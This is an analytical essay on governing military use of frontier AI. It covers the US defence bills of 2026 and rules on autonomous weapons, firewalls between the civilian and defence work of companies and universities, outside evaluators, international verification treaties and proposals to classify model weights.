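Emil Michael's evidence to a Senate subcommittee in May suggests the best argument against writing such rules into law. He said that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating" and that policy on autonomy would have to change more often, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was a space-based interceptor that would have to hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. A person who had to approve each shot might be too slow, and Congress amends laws slowly. The Senate draft partly meets this objection because it requires a way to intervene but does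 not require a person to approve every shot. Fast change is also a reason to want a law, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive and has asked to raise the budget of its autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year.

The House bill, by contrast, includes a framework to speed up the deployment of AI models in the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, also found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid. Both bills would have the Pentagon collect reports of AI incidents, which probably gives that provision the best chance of becoming law.

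The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206 (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). The Senate has not voted on its own version, because Democrats blocked debate on it in a dispute over the war with Iran and the level of spending. Staff from both chambers still began negotiating a joint text in September (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026). By 4 December, people familiar with the talks expected the final package within days (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It was not yet clear whether the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons had survived.

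If they have not, their sponsors will get another chance in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both are short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a law that Trump opposed would still need many Republican votes.

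Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, has a sponsor from each party. It would set minimum federal safeguards for powerful models and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as strict, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Its rules apply to developers, so it would complement limits on military use but could not replace them.

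### Boundaries inside companies and universities

Developers and universities can act without waiting for Congress. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want each institution to publish rules that protect its civilian AI research, disclose military funding and affiliations, and keep civilian and military staff, models, computers and money separate. They also want universities to prevent defence contracts from redirecting research programmes, and to ensure that students do classified work only if they have clearly chosen it. The details would vary because no single policy could suit every sector and country.

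Disclosure costs much less than a second set of staff and computers. An institution can change the rules it sets for itself, as OpenAI did when it removed its ban on military use without an announcement. If the rules are published, employees and journalists can at least compare each version with the last.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also suggest review boards that would consider the civil-military implications of AI projects, like the boards that already review biosafety and research on human subjects. A board might ask a team teaching drones to navigate forests whether an army would want the result, and whether the team should publish it. However, US human-subjects boards have power because federal rules require them for government-funded research, and no such rule would support a civil-military board. Under US rules, human-subjects boards also should not weigh the long-term effects of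 applying a study's findings, which the new boards would have to do. An army might want nearly any work on general-purpose models, so a board could end up approving everything or delaying everything.

A separate defence subsidiary would give military work its own managers and accounts. OpenAI already has one on paper, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, which received its 2025 Pentagon award. The United States also has long experience with internal barriers in defence firms. When a foreign group such as Britain's BAE Systems owns an American contractor, the Pentagon can require American outside directors and limit what the parent company sees. But these barriers protect military secrets from the parent and were not designed to keep military priorities out of its civilian work.

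### One base model for both sides

Training a frontier model is so expensive that a civilian division and a defence subsidiary would probably share a base model, which is a model not yet adapted to particular jobs. The civilian division might turn it into an assistant for hospitals while the subsidiary adapted a copy for air force planners.

The subsidiary could have its own copy of the weights, training data, logs and cleared staff. Nothing an officer typed would reach the hospitals' version. But work on the base model would still improve both products, and some DeepMind staff object to that. The air force might also influence the base model. If it were a large customer, managers would have a reason to train the model on satellite photographs before the two versions split.

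Complete separation could make both versions less safe. If hospital staff found that the model invented measurements when an image was blurred, the air force would need to know, because its copy would probably do the same. The civilian side could easily send that warning, but if the subsidiary found the fault first, on a secret network, its staff might be unable to describe it to colleagues who lack clearances. A sensible boundary would block prompts, customer data and money but let descriptions of faults through once a cleared reviewer had removed any secrets.

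A boundary can work when both sides share a base model if its purpose is to protect users' data or let staff avoid direct military work. But it gives the civilian side no control over what the air force does with the model. That control would require the parent company to keep the right to withhold or restrict the next version, and the D.C. Circuit's majority treated Anthropic's power over future versions of Claude as a supply chain risk.

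### Evaluators and scholars outside government

In September 2026 Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies. An evaluator who worked there every day could follow a model through training and question the people who built it, while officials using the executive order's process may see the model only in the last 30 days. Embedding evaluators would require salaries and staff time, and would increase the risk of leaks.

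Nuclear regulation also offers a precedent for embedded evaluators. The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them between plants so that they do not become too close to one operator. But the NRC pays its inspectors and the law gives them access, whereas a company can withdraw access from evaluators it has invited. Embedded evaluators without security clearances might also see nothing of the model versions built for the Pentagon.

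*Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes a research body that would not need access to models. About 14 resident scholars would study how companies and states behave. They might establish the agreed facts after an incident, or examine whether safety frameworks constrain developers. The body would have its own board and be located away from political capitals, and donors could not take back their endowment. Wallsten puts the cost at about $12 million a year. To cover this by spending 4 to 5 per cent of its endowment annually, the body would need $240 million to $300 million, which is close to the $280 million trust behind Meta's Oversight Board.

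Wallsten bases the design on how other institutions lost their independence or closed. Governments renamed the American and British safety institutes within two years, and Oxford University closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 although it still had funding. Industry-funded bodies tend to seek consensus. He overstates the British case, since the British institute's research remains broad, but the American case supports him.

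His main model, the RAND Corporation, makes the case for avoiding state money less clear. RAND's researchers developed much of the vocabulary of nuclear deterrence, such as "second-strike capability", and the US Air Force paid for most of their work in RAND's early years. Military funding did not prevent original thinking, although it may have influenced which questions the researchers asked.

The body's main weakness is that scholars without security clearances or access to models could not tell whether the NSA's threshold was right or whether an army was respecting a contract. Wallsten leaves model testing to other institutions, so his proposal would not move any of the five government functions. He also warns that founders shape an institution through its board and mandate long after they leave. That would be a particular problem if the endowment came from people who had made their money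 in AI.

### Agreements between states

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a system modelled on the control of nuclear energy. Governments would require companies to report large training runs and assess their risks. An International AI Agency would monitor whether each country enforced common safeguards, and a separate treaty would allow only countries that enforced them to import the most advanced chips. Countries would have reason to comply because frontier models need huge numbers of these chips and very few companies can make them. Belfield expects this to take years or decades.

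The proposed agency would have the same conflict as the old Atomic Energy Commission, because it would promote AI research and share its benefits while monitoring compliance. One reason to combine these roles is that access to the benefits would encourage countries to accept inspection.

Inspectors would also find it hard to tell civilian work from military work. Belfield describes one method, sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late reply suggests that the chip is busy, perhaps with an unreported training run, but does not reveal what it is computing. This protects trade secrets, but it also means that inspectors cannot tell whether the result will be a hospital assistant or a targeting system, and a general-purpose model may be both.

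Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models at highly secure sites. The project would bring companies and states closer together, though he argues that it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than one run by a single country or by large technology companies. It would be by far the most expensive proposal. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could need five gigawatts of power and a cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

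Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a voluntary group of states that would agree on how to test AI weapons and update the standards as the technology changed. Each state would test its own weapons with its own staff, so it wouldn't have to reveal secrets, but other states couldn't be sure it had tested honestly.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to work on checking that kind of promise. They cite a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can yet show that a military model lacks a forbidden capability. Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI. They hypothesize that it predicts danger better in military systems than in general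 ones, but they have not tested this and call for research on it.

Fujimoto and Benz also present arguments against their own position. A state that opens its systems to inspection may expose weaknesses to an enemy. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation, partly because the same research can serve medicine or war and private companies do much of it. Both difficulties apply to AI, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that states should at least start talking and proceed cautiously. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which belongs to the Energy Department, so researchers with ties to the state can still work on restraining weapons.

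### The case for closer state protection

Separation does little good if a foreign intelligence service steals the model. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that the leading laboratories are already strategic targets and that no company can defend itself alone against a determined state. He cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI describing attacks that could paralyse a data centre while costing less than $20,000. Belfield, who favours civilian institutions, also wrote in 2024 that no AI company had good enough security to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees, let alone a state.

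Arnold would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Developers of riskier ones would have to publish safety information and accept state-enforced secrecy for their most sensitive assets, such as model weights. The most dangerous models would stay in data centres that the government audits. Their weights and the methods for building them would become state secrets, and everyone working on them would need a security clearance. He sees the government's share of the spending as an investment in the laboratories, which might make the rules easier for companies to accept.

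Classification would seriously hinder safety research. Clearance requirements would exclude most foreign researchers, and scientists could not publish a flaw in a model whose design was secret. Arnold, who has written about the harms of government secrecy, would limit the strictest rules to the most dangerous models, but those are also the models that most need outside scrutiny. Classification also would not restrict open-weight models from China.

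His comparison with private nuclear facilities also supports a different arrangement. Private guards protect American nuclear power plants under rules set by the NRC, a civilian regulator, so a site can have strict security without coming under military control. A bill that Arnold supports, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a guide to protecting advanced models from theft and sabotage. The NSA could write this guide without deciding which models are dangerous.
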